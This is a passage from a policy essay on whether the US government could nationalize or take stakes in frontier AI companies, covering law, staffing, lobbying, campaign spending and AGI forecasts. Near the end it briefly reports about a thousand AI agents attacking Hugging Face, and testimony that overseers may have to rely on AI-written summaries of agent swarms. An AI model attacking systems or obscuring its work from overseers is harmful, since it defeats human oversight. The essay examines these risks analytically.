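The government might pay little or nothing for a company that had failed, because just compensation under the Fifth Amendment is close to zero when shares are worthless. When General Motors went through bankruptcy in 2009, its old shareholders got nothing. Schneier and Sanders's proposal covers only failed companies, and they want no golden parachute for investors or executives. Under their proposal, public agencies similar to the national laboratories would develop the models, and regulated utilities would run the data centers.

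Senator Bernie Sanders has a plan that doesn't depend on a failure. Your AI Reference (2026) describes it as a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in stock. At the autumn valuations, the government would receive at least $1.7 trillion in OpenAI and Anthropic shares. It would pay no compensation, because a tax isn't normally a taking. The companies would surely argue that this tax was in fact a taking, and they might win. The plan would need an act of Congress in any case.

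A government could also regulate first and buy later. A licensing law that kept a developer's best model off the market would reduce the company's value, and courts rarely require compensation for ordinary regulation. But if a judge concluded that officials had regulated to lower the purchase price, the judge could disregard the drop in value.

The price will tend to be highest when the government most wants to buy. A developer that seemed close to AGI would be extremely expensive, while one that investors had abandoned would probably have less impressive models. The exception is a company with excellent technology that can't pay its data-center bills. Such a failure seems the most likely way for a frontier developer to end up in public ownership, since the government could present the takeover as a rescue and shareholders whose stock was worth little would have less reason to resist.

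### Would the staff stay?

A frontier developer relies on a few thousand specialists who could resign after a takeover. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab to imagine a scenario in which the government forces Anthropic to remove Claude's refusals to do certain military work. The job takes twice as long as usual because nobody stays late for it. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganize. Investors and business customers get nervous, the government props the company up in exchange for board seats, and eventually it controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

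Nearly everything goes wrong in this thought experiment, but some of its assumptions are sound. Much of what makes a lab successful isn't written down, California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements, and many leading researchers are rich enough to quit.

The best real evidence about how staff might react is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Almost an entire lab can evidently act together over a weekend. But Microsoft had offered those employees jobs, and many of them stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed. In 2018, when principle was the main issue, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a military contract for analyzing drone footage, but only about a dozen resigned. Google still let the contract expire, so the protest worked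 without a mass departure.

How many people left would also depend on where they could go. If the government took over one developer, its competitors would immediately start hiring the staff. If it took over all the frontier developers, researchers who objected would have to retire, move to a smaller company or go abroad.

If a nationalized lab classified its main research, it could lock out a large share of its own scientists, because many researchers are foreign nationals and the US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States, though where someone studied is an imperfect guide to citizenship. The government would also have some leverage over foreign researchers, since, as jhallard notes,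 it could speed up or delay visas to steer them toward the labs it favored.

Pay would be another problem. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers like civil servants and let anyone who objected leave. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just under $200,000 a year, while Meta has offered star researchers packages worth tens of millions. The government could avoid the pay scale by hiring a contractor to run the lab, as it does at 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, and that contractor might be the company's old management.

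A government owner would also depend on suppliers it didn't own, such as the cloud providers, and would take on contracts with them worth billions of dollars. The government could use the Defense Production Act to get priority at American data centers, but not at the Taiwanese factories that make most advanced AI chips.

Ownership would not give the government a monopoly on the technology either. Khanna (2026) argues in *Who should own AI?* that AI differs from uranium because the know-how has already spread through thousands of researchers, open-source projects and freely downloadable Chinese models. This is a strong objection to nationalization as a way to contain AI in general, but a weaker one if officials want a particular model whose weights have never leaked.

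jhallard expects the staff's leverage to shrink. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart under pressure, but one with 15 executives overseeing automated research would look more like a defense contractor, which governments know how to manage. The forecast runs through the arrival of AGI, which could by definition do most of the staff's work. A patient government might therefore find a takeover much easier after AGI than before it, at least as far as staff are concerned.

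### Block or price?

The law would probably block a president who tried to seize an unwilling developer without Congress. *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, involved similar facts, and the power to requisition property no longer exists. But a quick win in court would protect a developer less than it protected the steel companies. They got their mills back in working order, but officials who held a developer for 55 days, as long as the government held the mills, could copy its weights. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but the company might never be sure that they had.

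A president and Congress acting together could overcome these obstacles. They could authorize the takeover, borrow the money, exempt the staff from federal pay rules and give foreign researchers special permission to stay. But at the autumn valuations, they would be spending trillions of dollars and risking the American lead for control they could mostly get through licensing. That is a good reason to expect them not to do it, though a frightened Congress might decide that a takeover was worth the money and the risk.

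### Buying a share instead

The government can buy a stake in a company for far less than a takeover would cost. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it grants already promised to Intel under the CHIPS Act of 2022. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the administration has often taken shares in exchange for money that was originally meant to be given without taking ownership. In May 2026 the administration agreed to give $2.013 billion to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies in quantum computing in exchange for shares, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

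The leading AI developers are harder to take over because they don't depend on federal grants that officials could convert into shares. For the government to get shares, the companies would have to sell them or give them away.

On June 5, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) called this a strange convergence with Sanders. Semafor's *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares in Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. David Sacks opposed government equity and warned against nationalization, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*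 (Ma, 2026).

OpenAI was the most willing company. It had first pitched the idea in 2025, and the 5 percent stake it proposed would be worth about $70 billion at the autumn valuation. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the plan, and Anthropic was not part of the talks, according to investingLive (2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the conversations in early July as still "very preliminary". No deal appears to have followed.

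Even a voluntary deal might lack clear legal authority. Press argues that the Pentagon has never clearly explained what entitles it to buy shares in private companies. The Defense Production Act doesn't mention equity. Its section on financial incentives requires a presidential finding of an industrial shortfall, and the government doesn't seem to have made one for these purchases. A company that gets federal money is unlikely to sue over this. But if the Pentagon owned part of OpenAI and chose it over Google for a contract, Google could challenge the award as a conflict of interest, though no court has decided such a case.

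Congress is trying to limit government stakes in companies. The House bill on the Defense Production Act would forbid using the act to buy shares if the purchase brought the government's stake in a company to 15 percent or more. The Senate's defense bill would give Pentagon stakes a proper legal basis but cap the amounts and restrict the industries. Either bill would allow small stakes but make it harder to build a controlling one without a vote in Congress.

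### Anthropic's founders' share

Even a very large stake in Anthropic would bring little control. Fortune described the company's voting structure in October, after Anthropic filed to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

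Even if the government bought every other voting share, it would have only 49.9 percent of the vote on those matters and would lose to the founders. A 5 percent stake would carry about 2.5 percent of the vote if the ordinary shares split that 49.9 percent equally. The government might negotiate a veto along with its stake, as in a golden share, but the founders would have to agree. Otherwise it would need a law that took the founders' share or overrode the company's charter. A court would then have to decide what the share was worth without a market price to go by.

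The founders can also lose control without a law. Their special vote ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the holding company, so five of the seven would have to leave. The trust's power over the board has no end date but can be amended.

This structure protects well against an outsider who buys shares on the stock market, but less well against a government that can investigate seven people or offer them something they want. Those seven can agree to terms that the other shareholders can't block. But money may not persuade them, because each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote.

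## The political and economic weight of the AI industry

Congress could pass a law overriding a company's charter, so the founders' share protects Anthropic only while lawmakers leave the company alone. People who expect lawmakers to do that often argue that the AI industry has become too powerful to take over. Its companies lobby, its executives fund political campaigns and talk to the president, and its spending supports economic growth. In 2026 the industry used all these advantages, with mixed results.

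### Lobbying and access to the president

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

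These sums are small for such companies. OpenAI spent a record $2.22 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. At its late-November rate, the company earns that much revenue in less than half an hour. Developers could afford to lobby far more, so the totals are a poor measure of the influence they could have.

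Gifts to the president's causes are larger. Sam Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and another company he cofounded, Tools for Humanity, gave $5 million to the main pro-Trump super PAC, according to the Brennan Center. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.) Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that such gifts brought donors clear policy benefits. That is hard to prove, because Trump might have favored light regulation anyway.

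Access to Trump mattered in May. He was going to sign an executive order on frontier models on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The order he signed on June 2 cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30. But Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this only a "minor win" for the industry in BGR's analysis (2026). Officials still set the threshold for covered models and had a say in who got them early.

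Ten days later the Commerce Department's export order forced Anthropic's best models offline. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic was on bad terms with the administration, but OpenAI had much better connections, so a lack of political access may not fully explain the restrictions.

The industry has also so far failed to achieve its main goal in Congress, a federal law that overrides state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. The Brennan Center noted that Thom Tillis, the only senator to vote against removing it, had received the maximum legal contribution from Altman that year.

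### What the campaign money bought

In August 2025, some of the AI industry's most prominent figures set up Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports light regulation under a single federal law. Leading the Future (2026) reported to the Federal Election Commission that it had received $50.3 million by the end of that year. According to the donor list in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, almost all of it came from four people: the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

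The network had well-funded opponents, some of them with money from inside the industry. The table follows Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*.

| Groups | Main backers | Results in the November election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, about $75 million in all | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First, which wants binding safety rules | Anthropic, with $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
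| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which campaign against the industry's influence | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic barred the nonprofit Public First from spending the company's money on elections. But Public First's super PACs could draw on gifts from Anthropic's staff, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

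By Gage's count, groups favoring safety rules or opposing the AI industry spent $44.4 million on races, while industry groups spent $27.9 million. Citation Needed has a higher figure for the industry group Leading the Future, $37.6 million, which would still be less than the $44.4 million spent by the other side. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, was wrong about campaigns when he told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

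The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry kept one opponent out of Congress and probably gained very little on policy, although other politicians may have noticed that writing a law like the RAISE Act could bring millions of dollars in spending against them.

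After that, the AI groups mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* that Fairshake gives modest sums to many candidates who are going to win anyway, which rewards its allies and inflates its success rate. In 2026 Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

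Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race in November. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that the industry's groups had done badly while the safety groups "won big". Hashim is right about the industry's groups, but the claim about the safety groups needs qualifying. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and a candidate's party would have predicted most of the groups' results at least as well as who paid for the ads. Most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost. The election therefore doesn't show that industry money hurts a candidate or that safety money helps one.

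It probably did make lawmakers less afraid of the industry's money. According to White, much of these groups' power comes from lawmakers' fear of becoming a target. The crypto industry took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio in 2024, then spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate in 2026 and failed. Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics wasn't working.

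On the morning after the election, Hashim expected Democrats to have up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Hashim predicts that a law with tough safety standards and mandatory approval of the most powerful models will pass early in 2027, partly because Trump may decide that his advisers have misled him. The seat counts are much better evidence that Congress would pass such a law than that Trump would come to that view.

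### Growth, share prices and China

AI-related spending accounted for around 38 percent of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, according to a St. Louis Fed analysis cited in Wilkins's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. If the economy grew by 2.5 percent, AI-related spending would account for almost one percentage point of that growth.

Some economists think the true figure is far lower, mainly because of imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $60 million on chips from Taiwan. The national accounts record $100 million of investment and then subtract the $60 million of imports, so the project adds $40 million to American output. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, estimated that the net contribution of AI investment to growth in 2025 was close to zero.

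Total spending may matter more politically than this net figure, because it affects construction jobs and share prices. By Fortune's figures from October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI. That is more than four-fifths of the annual defense bill. Investors are nervous about anything that might interrupt this spending. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans on new data centers might affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in US capacity. A day later, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, and Reuters listed the Democrats' victory among investors' worries.

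The industry's economic weight is probably its best protection against a takeover. If the government seized one developer, investors would fear that others were next, and a president who watches the stock market would see their reaction within minutes. That weight offers much less protection against regulation. A safety test that costs a few million dollars and takes a month doesn't threaten $740 billion of construction. Even the June export order did no visible damage to the national economy.

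The other common argument for leaving the companies alone is that restraining them would help China. On September 14 Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" and that China's president had promised not to stand in AI's way. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

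The argument is strongest against a general slowdown that China wouldn't join. But rivalry with China is also the main reason people like Leopold Aschenbrenner expect a government AGI project. An official who believes that losing the race would be a disaster may not want to leave it to companies that sell to foreigners and are vulnerable to spies. Trump's conduct suggests that he doesn't follow the argument very strictly. His administration had restricted two of the best American models in June, and 15 days after the "HOAX" post he announced the White House safety accord.

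### What voters want

Americans have turned against data centers more clearly than against AI companies. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70 percent opposed building AI data centers in their area, mainly for environmental and quality-of-life reasons. In November, voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and governor's races.

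It is less certain how many people voted because of AI. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim thinks AI decided few races outside some local contests. Both could be right, because people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, and a Democrat who worries about data centers would usually have voted for the Democrat anyway.

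In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred faster development. The hacking incidents of 2026 came after the survey and are unlikely to have made people less cautious.

None of these questions was about who should own the companies. Someone who objects to gas turbines next door has no obvious reason to want the government to run OpenAI, and might prefer that nobody build the data center. Strong public support for drug regulation has never led to a serious movement to nationalize drug companies. If AI policy followed current public opinion, the most likely result would be stricter rules for private developers and fewer sites for their data centers.

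### What the companies ask for

Leading developers now say they want a federal law, and their proposals show what kind of regulation they could live with.

OpenAI published a blueprint on June 2, the day Trump signed his order. It proposes that Congress copy the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. Developers would also have to let CAISI evaluate a new model before release. Khan (2026) went through the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and found that CAISI couldn't stop a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The rule would therefore depend on Congress giving CAISI enough staff to keep up with every developer.

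Khan also worries that developers might go several years without either state rules or working federal ones. Congress can override state laws on the day it passes a bill, but there is no agreed way yet to measure loss of control or an AI's ability to improve itself. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests were ready.

Anthropic initially asked for more. On June 10 it published Amodei's essay calling for a power to block models, along with a framework modeled on aviation that would also let the government reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The export order came two days later.

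By contrast, under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, outside evaluators would assess models, but these evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge, who need not defer to its judgment. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't mention the harm from not blocking the model. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

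Hashim called the draft a step backward overall but praised its provisions on companies' security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has become more afraid of the government singling it out than of the government being unable to regulate everyone. This is understandable after the events of February and June. But a law could protect a company from arbitrary orders and still let officials suspend a model before holding a hearing, as drug law does in an emergency.

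Anthropic's draft is an awkward case for the forecast. It is about as close to pure arm's-length regulation as a law could be, since officials could stop a model only by winning in court. But it would protect the public poorly if a developer finished a dangerous model and the government needed weeks to prove it was dangerous.

Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, favors an industry self-regulator. American stockbrokers have one, called FINRA, which writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. It works as well as it does partly because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI version without that oversight would depend on competitors being willing to punish one another.

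### How regulatory capture would work

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulators normally end up serving the industry they are supposed to control, because a company gains a great deal from a favorable rule while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. Such capture can happen without bribery, since officials may rely on the industry for technical knowledge or hope to work there later.

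Aviation regulation, Amodei's model for AI, shows how relying on a company's own experts can weaken oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the work of certifying that a plane is safe, because they know it best. Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX. The company understated the importance of a new flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down, and the agency approved the plane without fully understanding the system. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress tightened certification in 2020, but Boeing remained a private company and the agency still delegates some of the work.

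AI regulators would depend on companies at least as much. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its testing methods together with the developers whose models it tests. Khan points out that an agency that can keep revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical skill. The blueprint doesn't mention the usual protections, which are public consultation and published reasons for each change.

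Regulatory capture would make private ownership more stable. A company with a friendly regulator has little reason to provoke the government, and officials can tell the public that they already have AI under control. A captured agency could also meet most of the formal conditions for arm's-length regulation. It can publish its rules, apply them to everyone and defend them in court, and the rules can still be too weak to stop a dangerous release. The forecast could therefore come true without anyone being much safer.

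Divisions within the AI industry make it harder for the industry to fully capture its regulators. Anthropic and executives at OpenAI funded opposing campaign groups, and a regulator that hears conflicting technical advice can learn from the disagreement. But both companies' proposals would override state laws, so officials would hear the same advice from both on that point.

### When power invites control

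The industry's size could also make a government takeover more likely. A company that says it will replace most office workers, and that its product might kill everyone, gives the government reasons to take over. Sacks and Ackerman both make versions of this argument, although Sacks wants to prevent a takeover and Ackerman wants one.

According to Wilkins, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told other technology executives in the spring that if they took everyone's white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military, the result would be nationalization. Palantir sells software to the military, so it suits Karp to say that cooperation is the safe course. But Altman, whose company does cooperate, has said that building AGI might be better as a government project, though he added that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory.

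So far, alarm has mostly led to proposals for regulation. In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about the existential risks of their own products. Within a week, members of both parties were promoting bills on model testing and mandatory shutdown switches, but the House went into recess without acting. Solender notes that large bipartisan laws have tended to follow crises, such as the pandemic. A wave of layoffs or a deadly accident might therefore lead Congress to pass legislation, which warnings alone have not done.

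One of the bills promoted that week, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a federal program to evaluate advanced AI. As introduced in 2025, it would also have the Energy Department draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization.

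## The objection that arm's-length rules cannot survive AGI

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill mentions nationalization only as a response to superintelligence. Many people accept that today's companies can stay private under outside regulation but doubt that this could last once a company had built AGI, or officials believed it had. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A credible AGI would give whoever controls it decisive military or economic power.
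2. States do not leave decisive power in private hands.
3. Arm's-length regulation is too slow and too weak to satisfy a state that understands the stakes.
4. Therefore the state will take control.

The argument has supporters with very different politics. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be allowed to hold. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) starts from espionage and says China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. It also notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

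"Control" in the conclusion could mean ownership, or only authority over the important decisions, which would leave the forecast's ownership claim intact.

### Aschenbrenner's dates

The best-known version of the argument is in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected the US government to ignore AI for too long and then act suddenly, as it did with Covid in March 2020, when Congress went from paying little attention to spending more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks. The trigger would be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese spies were inside the labs. The leading labs would then merge, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

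| Prediction in 2024 | Expected date | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Happened |
| Washington turns somber and debates a "Manhattan Project" | 2026–27 | Partly, and more in Congress than in the White House |
| A government AGI project is under way | Late 2026–28 | None announced |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | With the project | Nothing close |
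| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Aschenbrenner now expects it in 2028 |

Aschenbrenner has so far predicted technology much better than politics. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article that credits him with foreseeing AI spending on the scale of the US defense budget, Chinese spying on AI companies and the troubles of traditional software firms. He now runs a hedge fund that bets on such predictions. The fund lost 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026).

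The nearest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. It brings together 15 federal agencies, the national laboratories and companies, according to the government's page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that agencies have committed just over $5 billion to it across 278 projects. That is about 0.5% of $1 trillion, and the program doesn't put any frontier developer under government direction.

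The White House has sent mixed signals. When it announced the safety accord in September, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge makes more sense if Aschenbrenner is right about where AI is going than if AI is an ordinary consumer product.

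Aschenbrenner's forecast for the project runs to the end of 2028, so it's too early to call it wrong. The forecast is also milder than its reputation, because he wrote that the project might be literal nationalization but need not be. He thought it more likely that the labs would work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or would form a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government.

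### Would officials notice?

Officials would feel pressure to take control only if they believed that an AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage. They would see this most easily if the advantage came suddenly.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in one year. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July. At those rates, the transition would take 18 or 16 months instead of 12. That would be enough time for an executive order, but perhaps not for Congress to write a law and an agency to implement it.

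Slower progress also gives competitors time to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography this year, which suggests that neither is far ahead of the other. If three American companies reached AGI within a few months of one another, none of them would have decisive power over the rest. The United States might still have such power over other countries, but Washington would have to take over all three companies to secure it through ownership.

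Officials may also fail to recognize AGI when it arrives. The official term "super intelligence" won't help them, because the order announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies it to all AI. The strongest models are also unreleased. Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their best internal models can be safely released. Those models had not yet far surpassed people in virtually every field, but a model might reach AGI before its release, when few officials could see it.

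The history of the atomic bomb suggests how long recognition can take. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt about the bomb. The government responded with a committee, and Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, got $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, more than two years after the letter. If officials took as long after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, they would start a crash program in the middle of 2028, which is still within Aschenbrenner's dates.

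A delay in officials learning about AGI would help the forecast only briefly. If a company built AGI in secret and officials found out six months later, the company would have been private when AGI arrived. But officials would then have to decide what to do about a capability they had missed, and they would have good reason to distrust the company that hid it. The Cairo Review lists this kind of surprise among the events that could push Washington toward much tighter control, along with a Chinese breakthrough and a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold.

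The cryptographic discoveries are the best evidence so far of how officials react when private companies hold something obviously strategic. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that three government offices and eight technology companies issued separate public statements urging a rapid move to safer methods. Officials didn't seize the models. But the case is very recent, and the two companies involved had gone to the government themselves. Officials might have treated a company much more harshly if they had caught it hiding such a discovery.

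### When Washington took over, and when it didn't

Aschenbrenner calls it "insane" to suppose that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. Adam Thierer of R Street replies that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control, with much the same arguments about safety, security and jobs. Such calls have certainly been more common than government takeovers, but a few takeovers did happen, and it is more useful to examine them in detail than to count them.

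| Industry | What the US government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Ran nearly all of them from December 1917 | Returned them in March 1920, under stronger regulation |
| Atomic energy | Made it a state monopoly in 1946 | Allowed privately owned reactors under license from 1954; kept the weapons |
| Airport screening | Replaced the airlines' contractors with federal staff in 2002 | Still federal at most airports |
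| Large banks | Bought nonvoting shares in October 2008 | Sold its last common shares in Citigroup in December 2010 |
| General Motors | Took 61 percent in July 2009 | Sold its last shares in December 2013 |
| Biotechnology | Set research guidelines in 1976; tightened control of dangerous pathogens after 2001 | Companies stayed private throughout |

In most of these takeovers, private operation had visibly broken down. In the winter of 1917, trains bound for the Atlantic ports were so backed up that war supplies couldn't get through, and antitrust law made it hard for the railroads to pool their cars and tracks. General Motors was bankrupt. Airport screening is a more worrying precedent for AI companies, because it isn't clear that the screeners had broken any rule. The hijackers of September 11 probably carried short knives that passengers were then allowed to take on board. President George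 W. Bush still signed the law federalizing the screeners 69 days after the attacks.

Atomic energy seems to be the closest precedent for AGI, but the government didn't seize that industry from private owners. It had ordered and paid for the bomb from the beginning, so the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 mostly kept private companies out of an industry the state had created. Frontier developers built their models with investors' money, so to nationalize them Congress would have to take property they already own.

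Biotechnology shows that fear of a technology isn't enough to cause a government takeover. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because they might create new diseases. The government issued guidelines two years later, but they bound only the research it funded. Congress considered several bills to regulate the rest and passed none. Genentech, founded in 1976, went public in 1980. But no disaster came, and biotechnology's history would probably have been very different if an engineered microbe had killed a few thousand people in 1978.

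Officials could also cite an act of Congress for each takeover. President Woodrow Wilson, for example, used a 1916 army funding act to take over the railroads. This is consistent with the legal limits on seizure, which would very probably stop a president acting without Congress.

Whether a takeover lasted depended largely on what the government had taken. It gave back or sold the commercial businesses within about four and a half years, although railway unions campaigned to keep the trains under government control. It kept the weapons and most of the airport screening, which are security work and were never a profitable market. AGI would be both a weapon and a very large business. Aschenbrenner expects the government to divide it much as it divided atomic energy, keeping the military uses and letting companies develop civilian ones after the dangerous period has passed. Even a temporary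 takeover would refute the forecast if AGI arrived during it.

These cases make the second premise look too broad. States have often let private companies make decisive weapons, while insisting on deciding who gets them and when to use them. Aschenbrenner's own example is the B-29 bomber, which cost more to develop than the atomic bomb. Boeing built the bombers, and the US government controlled them without owning the company.

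AGI would be harder to regulate at arm's length than aircraft. Boeing hands over a finished aircraft, but an AI developer keeps the model, runs it and could sell its services to anyone. As Aschenbrenner points out, private companies help make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one. A developer with AGI would possess the complete system from the start. Officials could demand a copy for the military and still worry about what the company did with its own. They would want authority over how the company used it, which they could get by law or contract without buying a share.

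### Seventy-two hours and eighty-eight

The third premise, that arm's-length regulation is too slow, looks stronger than it did in 2024. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, in 88 hours.

New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a reportable incident had happened in the first minute of that run and OpenAI had noticed it immediately, the report would have been due 16 hours before the agents finished. If OpenAI had taken a day to notice, the report would have been due eight hours after they finished. California allows 15 days, which is longer than four such runs in a row.

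The comparison is a little unfair to the laws, because a reporting deadline only limits how late the company can tell the state. The company is still free to stop its agents within minutes. The more serious problem is that officials may not be able to do much with the report. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, says in his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that a company with automated research would have swarms hundreds of times larger than the roughly one thousand agents that attacked Hugging Face. He compares the remaining humans to the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on AI-written explanations to know what is going on. The report that reaches a regulator would be a summary of those explanations.

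Lawmaking is slower still. Kokotajlo estimates about a 50 percent chance that companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its standards would arrive only about three months before then. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligent AI could come as early as next year.

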